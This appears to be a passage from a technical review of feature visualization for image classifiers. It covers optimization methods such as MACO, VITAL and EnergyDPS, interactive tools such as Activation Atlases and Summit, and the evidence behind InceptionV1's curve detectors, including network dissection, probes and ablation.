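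Their own method, MACO, rules this out. Every wave has a *magnitude*, which is how strong it is, and a *phase*, which determines where its bright parts fall. MACO fixes all the magnitudes at their average over ImageNet photographs and searches only for the phases $\varphi$:

$$\varphi^{*} = \arg\max_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[a\left(\tau\left(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\right)\right)\right]$$

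Here $r$ stands for the fixed magnitudes, $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns waves back into pixels, and $\tau$ is a random transformation. The strip (0, 0, 1, 1) has magnitudes of 2 for the overall brightness, 1.41 for the coarse wave and 0 for the finest. The strip (0, 1, 0, 1) has magnitudes of 2, 0 and 2. If the magnitudes stay at 2, 1.41 and 0, the search can move the bright part, for example to (0, 1, 1, 0), but no choice of phases produces (0, 1, 0, 1). People recognize objects mainly by phase, so fixing the magnitudes harms recognizability less than one might expect.

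Fel and colleagues compared the methods on 500 class images. Six other classifiers recognized between 82 and 97 percent of MACO's images for a ResNetV2, a deep convolutional network, but only 20 to 64 percent of those from the 2017 method. For a vision transformer, the ranges were 48 to 84 percent for MACO and 25 to 62 percent for the 2017 method. The gain was much smaller on FID, a standard measure of how far a set of images is from real photographs. For the ResNetV2, MACO's images scored 313 and the 2017 method's scored 318, where lower is better. MACO also did better in a test with 174 people.

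They then removed parts of MACO on another transformer, FlexiViT:

| Version | FID | Class score reached |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 method | 259.0 | 3.22 |
| MACO | 211.0 | 5.12 |
| MACO without random cropping | 299.2 | 8.18 |
| MACO without cropping or added noise | 324.5 | 11.7 |

The last two versions also lack a mask that fades out unimportant areas, but the mask made little difference to these numbers. Removing the restraints raises the class score but makes the images less natural. Fel and colleagues call this an inherent trade-off, but the first two rows show that a better-chosen restraint can improve both the score and the naturalness of the images.

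MACO's advantage comes partly from its design, which forces images to share a property of photographs, while several of the measures reward likeness to photographs. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that if a network relies on a spurious pattern that photographs rarely contain, an image with natural magnitudes may fail to show it.

A better prior doesn't help much if the neuron is the wrong unit to visualize, and in transformers the choice of unit may be a bigger obstacle than noise. In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) used MACO to make an image that activates the six neurons that contributed most to a prediction, then checked whether the classifier assigned the image to the same class. A ResNet-50 did so 92 percent of the time, but a vision transformer only 11 percent. With features from a sparse autoencoder instead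 of neurons, the transformer's figure rose to 99 percent, while the ResNet-50's fell to 83.

The older method is still in use. Zhu and Cangelosi searched for images in Fourier coordinates for 1,000 steps, using random transformations. They visualized both classes and inner channels in three convolutional networks and one transformer. They report that the transformer's images were more diffuse and suggest that larger models have more abstract features. But their largest model was also their only transformer, so the difference could be due to its architecture rather than its size. They judged the images only by eye.

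### Matching activations instead of maximizing them

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) replaces maximization with a search for an image whose activations in several layers are distributed like those of a set of reference photographs. Suppose that a channel's activations at four positions are (5, 1, 4, 2) in the generated image and 6, 1, 1 and 0 in the reference. VITAL pairs them by rank, largest with largest, which gives the target (6, 0, 1, 1). The loss is the average squared difference, (1 + 1 + 9 + 1)/4 = 3. Most of it comes from the 4, because the generated image has two strong activations and the reference has only one. Repeating a pattern, which the channel objective of 2017 rewarded, therefore increases the loss.

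The references are random photographs of the class when visualizing a class, and the image crops that activate the neuron most when visualizing an inner neuron. These crops may share a background, so VITAL also multiplies the activations by attribution scores that estimate how much each activation mattered to the neuron. If grass often appears behind birds but contributes nothing to a beak neuron, the scores should keep the grass out of the visualization.

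Görgün and colleagues measured how often the visualized network assigned an image to the right class, its FID, and how often CLIP, a separate model trained on images and text, recognized the class. For a ResNet50 they report:

| Method | Right class, own network | FID | Right class, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 method | 21.3% | 422 | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 361 | 12.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 36 | 29.9% |
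| VITAL | 99.9% | 59 | 66.6% |
| Real photographs | – | – | 69.1% |

DeepInversion, an earlier method for class images, also uses activation statistics. VITAL's advantage over the two maximizing methods is large, though not quite as large as the VITAL paper claims. The paper describes the method's FID as more than ten times better, but compared with MACO this is true for only two of the five networks. In a study with 58 people, participants also rated VITAL's images higher than the alternatives.

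MACO scores surprisingly low in the comparison with VITAL. A ResNet50 recognized fewer than a third of the MACO images made for it, whereas in Fel and colleagues' tests, other classifiers recognized most of MACO's ResNetV2 images. The networks and image sizes differ, and perhaps the settings do too, so part of VITAL's lead may come from how each group ran MACO.

VITAL's image of a zebra resembles its reference photographs, which people labelled "zebra", and the classifier's lower layers preserve a lot of detail about what is in those photographs. So CLIP would probably recognize the image even if the classifier had learned little about zebras beyond their stripes. For one transformer, CLIP recognized 68.2 percent of VITAL's images and 64.8 percent of the real photographs. This suggests that the test favors typical-looking images, whether or not they are faithful to the network.

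An interactive tool would have to compute these images in advance because they are slow to generate. A class image takes about 40 seconds with VITAL and 23 to 28 seconds with MACO, and an image for an inner neuron takes two to three minutes with VITAL.

### Sampling instead of searching for a maximum

In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) object to the idea of a single best image. A coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time illustrates their argument. The most likely sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, but typical sequences have only about 60. Similarly, the image with the highest activation minus penalty can be very unlike the images that usually activate a neuron.

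They propose to describe a feature by a whole distribution of images. Among all distributions with a high enough average activation, they choose the one closest to the distribution of natural images, $p(x)$. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The solution is

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)}$$

where $s(x)$ is the feature's activation and $\beta$ controls its influence. Suppose that 90 percent of natural images have an activation of 0, 9 percent have 2 and 1 percent have 4. With $\beta = 1$, the shares become 43, 32 and 26 percent. With $\beta = 2$, they are 3, 14 and 84 percent. Strongly activating images become more common, but weaker ones don't vanish abruptly, as they do when a program keeps only photographs above some threshold. With a threshold, many of the selected images are only just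 above it, and a small change in the threshold can replace them.

EnergyDPS draws images from this distribution using a *diffusion model*, which turns random noise into an image over many small steps. At every step, the method predicts the finished image, computes the gradient of the feature's activation on that prediction, and nudges the process towards a higher activation.

A test on 100 sparse autoencoder features from DINOv3, a vision model, compared EnergyDPS with MACO and DiffExplainer, which steers a diffusion model through text prompts. Each method was tuned to reach similar activations. On one automatic measure of image quality, EnergyDPS scored 0.58, MACO 0.42 and DiffExplainer 0.33. On another, EnergyDPS and DiffExplainer were almost level at 6.78 and 6.75, while MACO scored 4.49. Four people who didn't know which method had made which images also rated their clarity from 1 to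 4. The average ratings were 2.92 for EnergyDPS, 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer.

Matching the activations makes this comparison fairer than most, because no method could gain from pretty images that the feature barely responds to. But a diffusion model supplies natural-looking images whatever the feature is, so the quality scores are weak evidence that EnergyDPS explains features better. Fel and colleagues had left methods with learned priors out of their benchmark for this reason. EnergyDPS is also slower than MACO and needs more memory. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their prior may favour natural-looking explanations and miss evidence that the model uses but that doesn't look natural, a weakness the 2016 generator also had.

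## Interfaces built around feature visualization, 2015 to 2019

An optimized image suggests what could activate a neuron strongly, but it doesn't show whether the neuron is active in a given photograph or what the network does with the activation. Between 2015 and 2019, researchers built interactive displays that add this information. The earliest put optimized images beside live activations. Later ones used the images as labels, so a user sees a picture of a floppy ear where other tools showed only a neuron's number.

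### Live activations from a webcam

*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Deep Visualization Toolbox, which runs webcam video through a network and draws all the activations of a chosen layer. The paper's network was very similar to AlexNet, a widely used ImageNet classifier. Its fifth convolutional layer has 256 channels with 13 by 13 positions each, and the toolbox draws each channel as a small grey picture. When the user selects a channel, the toolbox enlarges its activations. Beside them it shows nine optimized images, the nine training images that activate the channel most, and deconvnet projections of those training images.

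All nine training images for channel 151 are human faces. The researchers showed the network other pictures and found that the channel also responds to the faces of cats and lions. By moving around in front of the camera, they saw that it keeps responding when a face's size, pose or lighting changes. ImageNet has no class for faces, so the network learned this without anyone labelling a face.

Channel 2 was more surprising. It responded most strongly to dog faces, the only thing of note in its top nine images, but it also responded to flowers on a blanket. The optimized images partly showed the response to flowers, but the top nine did not show it at all. If 1,000 training images of dogs activated a channel at 8 or more, and 5,000 images of flowers activated it at about 5, the top nine would all be dogs, even though most of the images that activated the channel contained flowers. A live display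 also shows moderate activations, so it can reveal the response to flowers, but only if someone shows the network flowers.

Yosinski and colleagues were surprised to find so many specific detectors in the later convolutional layers, including ones for text, flowers, fruit and faces, because they had expected the network to spread such information over many channels. But they didn't count how many channels were this specific, and a channel that responds to both dogs and flowers fits the pattern less well. They also saw that when the camera showed a person and no object from ImageNet's 1,000 classes, camera noise alone changed the class probabilities considerably. Many detectors in the convolutional layers were much steadier, a difference that optimized images could not have revealed.

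However, the toolbox computes only the activations and gradients live. Searching 1.3 million training images for the top nine for each unit took 40 hours, according to the program's instructions, which are reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' index entry *Deep Visualization Toolbox*. The toolbox therefore loads the optimized images and the training images as stored pictures, and it came with these for only one network. People who wanted to study their own network could see its activations and gradients immediately but had to compute the other images outside the program. They also had to pick channels themselves, since 256 small maps of activations don't show which channels matter for the prediction.

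### A Labrador in three steps

In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) tried to answer that question by combining feature visualization with attribution and a method for grouping neurons. They thought machine learning researchers had developed such methods in isolation, while interface designers had made little use of them. ActiVis, for example, draws a neuron as a column of circles, and the user has to guess what the neuron responds to.

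"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" (2018) uses a photograph of a Labrador retriever as one of its examples. The interface takes GoogLeNet's activations at one position in a layer, sorts them by size, and shows each channel's value next to an image optimized to activate that channel. The researchers call this a *semantic dictionary*, and for the Labrador its entries include images that look like floppy ears. They preferred images to words because GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors, and the word "ear" would hide the differences between them, which seem to be in the ear's length and droop and in what surrounds it.

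The interface can also make one image from all the activations at a position. Repeating this at every position produces a grid of small images arranged to match the photograph, with larger images where the activations are stronger. The grid shows what the layer detected and where, but not whether any of it affected the result.

For that, the interface uses attribution. It multiplies each activation by the gradient of the class score with respect to that activation. With invented numbers, a position near the dog's ear might look like this:

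| Channel | Activation | Gradient of the "Labrador retriever" score | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floppy ear | 5 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Fur | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog snout | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Fur has the second-largest activation but no effect on this score. The attributions at the position add up to 2.5, which shows that the position matters but not that the ear is the main reason. Adding up one channel's attributions over all positions shows that the floppy-ear detector matters but not where it found an ear. To see where, the user can point at the channel to get a heatmap of its activations over the photograph. Clicking on the channel brings up the lower-layer channels that contributed most to it and the higher-layer channels it supports most.

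Even so, a layer has hundreds of channels and tens of thousands of neurons. The last step reduces them to a few groups by *non-negative matrix factorization*. This writes a table of activations, with a row for each position and a column for each channel, approximately as a product of two smaller tables without negative numbers. Suppose that three positions on the Labrador have these activations:

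| Position | Ear channel A | Ear channel B | Snout channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left ear | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Right ear | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Nose | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Two groups reproduce the table exactly. One mixes the ear channels in the proportions (2, 1, 0) and has strengths of 2, 1 and 0 at the three positions. The other is the snout channel alone, with strengths of 0, 0 and 3. The interface can now show two images and two heatmaps instead of nine numbers. But if ear channel B had an activation of 2 at the right ear, two groups could no longer reproduce the table exactly, and the display would hide a difference between the ears. Each photograph also needs its own groups, so a user can't follow a group from one photograph to another.

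### When the label is wrong

A semantic dictionary assumes that a channel means the same thing whenever it is active. The toolbox's channel 2 violates this assumption because it responds to both dog faces and flowers. If a semantic dictionary labeled the channel with its strongest stimulus, it would show a dog's face over the flowers on the blanket. The label would not show this ambiguity, and the user might conclude that the network had mistaken the flowers for a dog. Olah and colleagues knew that GoogLeNet has such polysemantic channels, and suggested displaying several diverse images for each channel or replacing channels with better-chosen directions.

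In "The Building Blocks of Interpretability", Olah and colleagues were also concerned about the reliability of attribution. They considered it safe between neighbouring layers, where the relationship is nearly linear. Over longer distances, they relied on their experience that attribution from high-level features to the output is more consistent than attribution to pixels, but the article reports no measurements of this. For the spatial attribution maps, they also changed how gradients pass through GoogLeNet's pooling layers, because the real gradients were full of noise and checkerboard patterns. This makes the maps easier to read, but they no longer show the network's exact gradient.

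### One million activations on a map

An interface for a single photograph can't show what the network has learned overall. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), Carter, Armstrong and colleagues extended the approach to a whole dataset. They made their atlases of InceptionV1, which is another name for GoogLeNet, as follows:

1. Run one million random ImageNet training photographs through the network up to a chosen layer.
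2. Keep the activations at one random position in each photograph, avoiding the edges. Each is a list of several hundred numbers, one per channel.
3. Place the million lists on a plane with UMAP, a dimensionality reduction method similar to t-SNE.
4. Draw a grid over the plane and average the activations in each cell.
5. Make an optimized image for each average, and label it with the class whose score it raises most.

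The target in the last step is a direction, $v$, and not a single channel. The usual objective is the dot product of $v$ with the activations $h$ that the image produces, but Carter and colleagues multiplied this by a power of the cosine similarity:

$$(h \cdot v)\left(\frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert h \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}\right)^{n}$$

If $v$ is (1, 1), an image that produces (4, 0) has a dot product of 4, and one that produces (1.5, 1.5) has a dot product of 3. Ranked by dot product alone, the first image would score higher, although it leaves the second channel inactive. With $n = 2$, the values become 2 and 3, so the image with the right mixture scores higher.

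In the atlas of a middle layer, animal heads fill one corner. Below them are fur, then legs and feet, then bare ground, which gives way to beaches and water. Text, people and fruit have their own regions. Atlases of different layers also show how features combine. Sand and water are separate in the middle layer, and both raise the score for "sandbar". A later layer has an image that contains both.

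An atlas shows combinations of channels that actually occur, which a gallery of single-channel images can't show. But it loses information at every step. UMAP reduces hundreds of dimensions to two, so neighbours on the map may differ and similar activations may be separated. Carter and colleagues traced a path through the fruit region along which the number of fruits seems to change smoothly, but noted that they didn't know what route it takes in the original space. UMAP's settings and the grid size can also change the map.

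Averaging can also make a cell's image misleading. If half the activations in a cell are (4, 0) and half are (0, 4), the average is (2, 2), and the image shows a mixture that none of the photographs produced. If 99 out of 100 activations are alike, the image doesn't show the one that differs.

The researchers also tried ordinary clustering in the full space, where an average is more likely to resemble real activations. They rejected it mainly because the images looked worse and were harder to interpret, a judgment they admitted was subjective. That seems a risky criterion for a scientific display, since an image may be easy to read only because averaging has hidden the awkward cases. They also preferred a grid because it lets viewers zoom in to smaller cells, which is a better reason.

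### The baseball and the whale

Carter and colleagues also used atlases to look for confusions between classes. For "grey whale" and "great white shark", they selected activations that contribute strongly to the classes. They arranged these from left to right by how much more they support one class than the other, with similar activations close together vertically. One image on the shark side seemed to combine a shark's white teeth and pink mouth with the red stitching of a baseball. In an atlas of the last layer before the class scores, the same detector supported various kinds of ball, most of all "baseball".

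The researchers guessed that the network used one detector for both baseballs and sharks. If so, adding a baseball to a picture of a whale should make the network more likely to classify it as a shark. They pasted a small picture of a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, and the top class changed to "great white shark". With a larger baseball, it changed to "baseball".

They then repeated the test on a larger scale, trying ten patches on 1,000 training photographs for each of several pairs of classes. The classification changed to the predicted class for about two in five photographs, or about one in two when they used the best corner and size for each patch. They also tested patches of random noise to check that the effect didn't come just from covering up the evidence for the original class.

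This is much stronger evidence than a plausible picture, because the atlas led to a prediction that could have failed. The prediction partly failed for frying pans and woks, as noodles in a frying pan were less effective at lowering the original score. The researchers thought this made sense because the noodle images had been nearer the middle of the display.

The experiment doesn't establish the whole explanation. Whales and sharks look alike, so a photograph of almost any object might disturb the network enough to make it confuse the two. Random noise is a weak control for this, and patches of cups or shoes would have been better. The result also doesn't show that the baseball acts through the detector in the atlas. One could test this by setting the detector's activation to zero and checking whether the baseball still has its effect. Carter and colleagues say that not every comparison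 reveals such patches, that they tested only one network, and that a different approach would probably work better for finding patches systematically.

### Summit and the people holding fish

The atlas has no lines between its images, so it doesn't show which features feed into which. Researchers at Georgia Tech, one of whom had also worked on ActiVis, built *Summit* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) to show these connections for a whole class at a time. It reduces the photographs of a class to a graph whose nodes are channels of InceptionV1, drawn as optimized images.

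To choose the channels, Summit takes each channel's highest activation anywhere in a photograph. It records the strongest channels until they account for about 3 percent of the layer's total, then counts how often each channel made the list over all the photographs of the class. For the connections, it uses the fact that a convolutional layer adds up separate contributions from the channels below. With $X_i$ as the activations of channel $i$ and $K_i^{(j)}$ as the part of channel $j$'s filter that reads them, the influence of $i$ on $j$ is the highest value in the map

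$$X_i * K_i^{(j)}$$

where $*$ means sliding the filter over the activations. Summit records the five most influential channels for each channel in the next layer and again counts over all photographs. Finally, it ranks the channels with a version of PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages, which favours channels that have high counts and strong connections to other important channels.

The interface follows VisMaster's rule of analysing first and then showing what is important. A UMAP plot has a dot for each of the 1,000 classes, and a sidebar lists the classes with their accuracy. Choosing a class brings up its graph. The user can zoom, hide less important channels with a slider, and point at a channel to see ten image patches that activate it strongly. Moving the pointer across the channel shows four more optimized images, made to differ from one another.

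The best-known example is the tench, a fish. The early layers of its graph contain many detectors for fingers, hands and people, but none for fish or water. Detectors for fish and scales appear only in a middle layer, where one channel seems to respond to hands holding a fish. The researchers found that most of the training photographs show a person holding up the catch, and concluded that the network uses people to recognize tench. The graph for the lionfish, which people don't normally hold because of its venomous spines, has no detectors for people.

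The conclusion is plausible, but the graph is weaker evidence for it than it looks. Summit selects channels based on their activity and their effect on channels in the next layer. The graph ends before the class scores, so it doesn't measure whether a channel raises the score for "tench". People detectors would be active in photographs of people holding fish even if they had no effect on that score. The lionfish comparison doesn't show that they have an effect either, because the detectors would be inactive in photographs without people whether or not they affected the score. A more direct test would be to cover the hands and see whether the score falls, or to paste hands into photographs of other fish, much as Carter and colleagues did with the baseball.

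Hohman and colleagues found five channels that were highly active for many classes but responded to irrelevant things, such as the frame of the image. Summit had ranked these channels as important, so the researchers removed them and recomputed all the graphs.

Because of how Summit counts, its graph also shows mostly channels that strengthen a feature and few that suppress it. A channel that strongly suppresses another makes a negative contribution everywhere, so its highest value is low and it is unlikely to be among the five recorded. The graph also merges different kinds of photograph. If half the tench photographs activated one chain of channels and the other half activated another, the graph would contain both, and a user could easily mistake them for parts of a single process.

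### Evaluation and upkeep

None of the four publications reports a user study. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* calls its own interfaces "speculative". Hohman and colleagues presented Summit to researchers in industry and government laboratories and discussed plans for long-term studies on the researchers' own models, but the paper has no results from those studies. The discoveries all came from people who had built the tools. Subramonyam and Hullman's objection to case studies applies here too.

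Much of this work depended on Lucid, a library for making optimized images, written mostly by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* and Summit both used it. Lucid's instructions describe it as research code maintained by volunteers. It was written for the machine learning software TensorFlow but doesn't support version 2. Ecosyste.ms lists the project as archived, with the last change in February 2023. Another library, torch lucent, recreates some of Lucid's worked examples for PyTorch. The Deep Visualization Toolbox is older and needs a modified version of Caffe, another machine learning package. When Ecosyste.ms checked the Toolbox in February 2024, its code had last changed in January 2020.

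Lucid also produced the images for Microscope, a website that OpenAI released in April 2020, as The Next Web's *Check out these gorgeous visualizations of popular neural networks* (2020) reported. The site stored visualizations of every significant layer and neuron in eight or nine vision networks (the announcement gives both numbers), and each neuron had its own link. OpenAI gave the example of a researcher who thinks that channel 447 of one InceptionV1 layer detects cars by combining a wheel detector with a window detector. Colleagues could follow links to see all three channels within seconds, whereas making the images took minutes, and visualizing whole networks could take hundreds of GPU hours. The site lets more people check whether the labels are right, but the images don't prove that the network builds the car detector from the other two.

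People still build browsers of this kind. Youngjin Shin's playground, also called *Feature Visualization*, has images for more than 1,500 units of InceptionV1. Neuronpedia is a similar tool for language models, where users can search over 50 million features and directions and change a model's behaviour by altering its activations.

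## Curve detectors, where feature visualization is one kind of evidence among several

Anyone can use Microscope to look at the stored images for a neuron and guess what it detects, but checking the guess can take much longer. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) report that they expected to need a week to understand ten neurons in InceptionV1 but spent months. The ten neurons are channels in mixed3b, an early layer, and the paper tests the claim that each detects curves of one particular orientation.

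The claim that a neuron detects curves can be wrong in several ways. The neuron might respond to something that often comes with curves, such as a clock face, or to any line with roughly the right slope. It might also respond to something unrelated, like the channel in the Deep Visualization Toolbox that responded to both dogs and flowers. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) offers seven kinds of evidence for the claim, and optimized images are only one of them.

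### What the neurons respond to

Every search for an image that maximizes one of these neurons produced a curve, even with the diversity term, which rewards a set of images for differing from each other. If a neuron responded about as strongly to something unrelated, some of the images would probably have shown it. The result also counts against the idea that these neurons detect clocks, because a neuron that depended on hands and numerals should have produced images containing them. Olah and colleagues write that everything in such an image was added because it raises the activation. This is slightly too strong, since the regularizers also shape the image, but the regularizers don't explain why the result is always a curve.

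Optimized images don't show what activates a neuron weakly. To study these weaker responses, Cammarata and colleagues sampled ImageNet images from the whole range of activations of one neuron, number 379, including the negative sums that ReLU turns into zero. The highest activations came from curves like the one in the optimized image, and weak activations came from curves that were too flat or slightly misaligned. Sums near zero came mostly from straight lines or images without arcs, and the most negative sums came from curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation. Cammarata then sorted over 800 images by hand without seeing the activations, and his categories matched the activations well. This makes it unlikely that the optimized image has little relation to what activates the neuron in practice.

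The weak activations are harder to interpret. Neuron 379 is active in only 11 percent of cases, usually weakly, and many of the weakly activating images contained no curve that Cammarata could see. To measure how much weak activations contribute to the neuron's output, the researchers multiplied each activation value by how often it occurs. If 1 percent of images activate a neuron at 500 and 10 percent activate it at 30, the strong activations contribute 5 to the average and the weak ones contribute 3. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55 percent of neuron 379's output.

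Cammarata and colleagues attribute the rest to labelling errors and noise. To support this, they multiplied the activations in the layer below by their weights into neuron 379, which gives their exact contributions to the neuron's summed input. They then made an optimized image of those contributions for each photograph. Many of these images revealed faint curves that the labelling had missed. But the layer below contains simpler curve detectors, so an image optimized for its neurons may well show a curve even if the photograph has no obvious one. The labeller was one of the researchers, and he reported that afterimages made subtle curves hard to judge. Some of the remaining 45 percent may therefore be a real secondary response.

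Clocks also complicate the evidence from photographs, because many of the images that activate neuron 379 most strongly show clocks. To avoid this problem, the researchers drew simple curves from scratch and varied their orientation and curvature. The most effective drawings raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on ImageNet. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference. The drawings contain no clocks, wheels or bowls, so the neuron can activate strongly without these objects.

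The researchers also drew angles to test whether any line with the right slope would activate the neuron. An angle activated it when one side lined up with part of the preferred curve, and activated it most strongly when both sides lined up. The response increased further as they rounded the angle into an arc. The neuron therefore responds more strongly to curves than to angles, although it still responds partially to straight edges in a narrow range of orientations. Barely visible changes to a drawn curve can also shift its activation by several standard deviations.

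For the fourth test, the researchers rotated photographs that activated one of the neurons. As a photograph turned, that neuron's activation gradually fell and activation rose in the neuron for the next orientation. A neuron that responded to round objects in general would have stayed active. The test also supports treating the neurons as a family that detects rotated versions of one shape. But the family doesn't cover the full circle evenly. It has two large gaps at the top of the range and smaller ones at the bottom, which the researchers attribute partly to other neurons, called double curve detectors, that respond to two different orientations.

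### How the network builds and uses them

Testing a neuron on images shows only how it responds to those images, whereas the weights determine its response to every possible image. Olah and colleagues therefore studied *circuits*, sets of features and the weights that connect them.

The curve detectors in mixed3b get most of their input from simpler curve detectors and line detectors in the layer below. A 5 by 5 grid of weights connects each early curve detector to each later one. If the two detectors have similar orientations, the large positive weights lie along a curve, with small negative or zero weights around them. If they have opposite orientations, the weights along the curve are negative. The later neuron in effect adds up evidence for short pieces of its curve in the right places.

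A simplified arch detector might have weights of 1 at the top of the arch and at its two feet, and −0.5 halfway between the feet. If an early detector for the same orientation has an activation of 2 at each of the three points on the arch, the weighted sum is 6. A horizontal line through the feet might produce an activation of 1 at each foot and halfway between them, for a sum of 1 − 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights, so their activations lower the sum.

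The researchers found no sign in the weights of a second cause of activation, which is evidence against a hidden preference that none of the test images triggered. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the researchers don't understand the role of many smaller weights, and the effects of these weights can add up. The grids they published also combine two successive layers of weights and ignore a ReLU between them.

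The weights leading out of the curve detectors show how later layers use their output. Detectors for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature combine curves in the expected arrangements. For example, a circle detector responds to differently oriented curves around its edge. This makes it unlikely that the curve response is a by-product that the rest of the network doesn't use, but it doesn't show how much the final classification depends on curves.

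Finally, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested their explanation in *Curve Circuits* by setting the weights of a small network by hand to implement the algorithm they thought they had found. The artificial curve neurons responded to drawn curves of many radii and orientations in approximately the same way as the natural ones. This is a stricter test than finding a plausible explanation after looking at the weights, because an explanation that left out something essential would probably have produced neurons that didn't work. The result shows that the algorithm is sufficient to detect drawn curves, which are an easier test than photographs, but it doesn't rule out that the natural neurons do something else as well.

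### Scoring a unit against labelled concepts

Months of work on ten neurons is not a practical way to survey a network. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated part of the job with a collection of images in which people had labelled more than 1,000 concepts, most of them pixel by pixel. For each unit (a channel, in this report's terms), the program marks the image areas where its activation is in the top 0.5 percent. It then compares the marked area $M$ with the area $L$ that people labelled as a given concept, over the whole dataset:

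$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap L|}{|M \cup L|}$$

If a unit marks 100 pixels, the label "lamp" covers 150, and the two overlap in 50, the score is 50/200 = 0.25. The unit gets the label with the highest score, and it counts as a detector if that score is above 0.04. This threshold is low, but a unit with a low score can still be a good detector. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) describe a unit that scored only 0.09 for airplanes but distinguished them from other objects with 85.6 percent accuracy when both groups were weighted equally.

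A person has to interpret an optimized image, and two people may disagree. Network Dissection applies the same measure to every unit, so researchers can count the concepts that match units in different layers or networks. But it can only find concepts in the collection. The labels cover scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, but not curves of a given orientation, so the method would probably give a curve detector a low score or a misleading label. This may partly explain why human raters accepted 71 percent of its labels for the interpretable units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer but only 37 percent in the first. For labels written by people, the figures were 91 and 82 percent.

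Bau and colleagues also used the score to test whether single units match concepts better than random mixtures of units do. They rotated the activations of a layer with 256 units, which replaces each unit with a random mixture of all of them, and found 80 percent fewer distinct concepts. For example, if one unit responds to curves and another to red, a 45-degree rotation turns activations of (4, 0) and (0, 4) into (2.8, 2.8) and (−2.8, 2.8), so the second new unit responds equally to curves and red. The network could still do its task just as well, because the next layer could undo the rotation. The rotated layer therefore contains the same information, even though its units match fewer concepts.

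### Reading information from a layer

A *linear probe* tests whether a network's activations contain information about a label. Researchers freeze the network, collect activations for labelled examples, and train a classifier to predict the label from a weighted sum of those activations. Alain and Bengio proposed using such probes on intermediate layers in 2016.

Suppose two images with a curve produce activations of (3, 1) and (5, 3) in a pair of neurons, and two images without a curve produce (3, 3) and (1, 1). Neither neuron alone separates the groups, since the first outputs 3 in both and the second outputs 1 and 3 in both. But the first activation minus the second is 2 with a curve and 0 without, so a probe could classify all four images correctly. An optimized image for either neuron might not look like a curve. A probe would work equally well after a rotation like the one above, because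 it could learn weights that reverse the rotation.

A probe can show that information is available even if it is spread over many neurons, and the probe's accuracy on new examples measures how easily that information can be read. But it doesn't show that the network uses the information, because training the probe creates a connection the network doesn't have. Bau and colleagues ran a similar test by training linear classifiers on several networks' activations to recognize human actions. Networks with more object detectors tended to do better, but the best one, a ResNet trained on ImageNet, had fewer object detectors than a ResNet trained on scenes, so counting recognizable units would not have identified the best network.

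### Changing an activation

To find out whether a network uses a unit, researchers can change its activation and see what happens, which is called an *intervention*. In their 2020 work, Bau and colleagues did this with a network that classifies photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They forced chosen units in the last convolutional layer to output zero, without retraining, and measured how well the network could still tell ski resorts from other scenes:

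| Units removed, out of 512 | Accuracy on ski resorts | Accuracy over all scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | – |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The 492 least important for ski resorts | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| Chance | 50% | 0.27% |

The four units most important for recognizing ski resorts detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. An optimized image could have suggested those labels, but it couldn't have shown that removing the units would eliminate more than half of the network's advantage over chance at this task. The researchers ranked the units on training images and measured the drop in accuracy on other images, so the result isn't just an effect of choosing the units whose removal lowered accuracy most on the test images.

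Average accuracy over all classes can hide the effect of removing a single unit. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports that removing one unit reduced a scene classifier's overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy fell much more for some classes than for others. The paper presents this uneven damage as a reply to researchers who had concluded from earlier experiments that highly selective units may even harm performance, and that finding the best inputs for single units may be misleading.

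Bau and colleagues also intervened on networks that generate images. Removing 20 tree units from a generator of church scenes eliminated more than half of the tree pixels, and the generator filled in parts of buildings that the trees had covered. Activating 20 door units could put a door in place of a window, but not in the sky. A unit's effect therefore depends on the rest of the scene, and an optimized image of the unit alone doesn't show this dependence.

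Interventions can mislead too. Removing a unit may have no effect because other units carry the same information, and setting several units to zero can produce a combination of activations that never otherwise occurs in the network. A suitable experiment on the curve detectors would turn off the detectors for one orientation at a time and check whether the circle detectors lose the corresponding part of their response.

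### Are curve detectors unusually clean?

Someone who accepts all seven kinds of evidence could still object that curves are a convenient example. They are simple to draw, the neurons are only a few layers from the pixels, and people already expected a vision system to detect curves. Cammarata and colleagues chose them partly for these reasons. They wanted to go a modest step beyond edge detectors, which nearly everyone accepts, and thought it would be progress if sceptics agreed that at least curve detectors exist.

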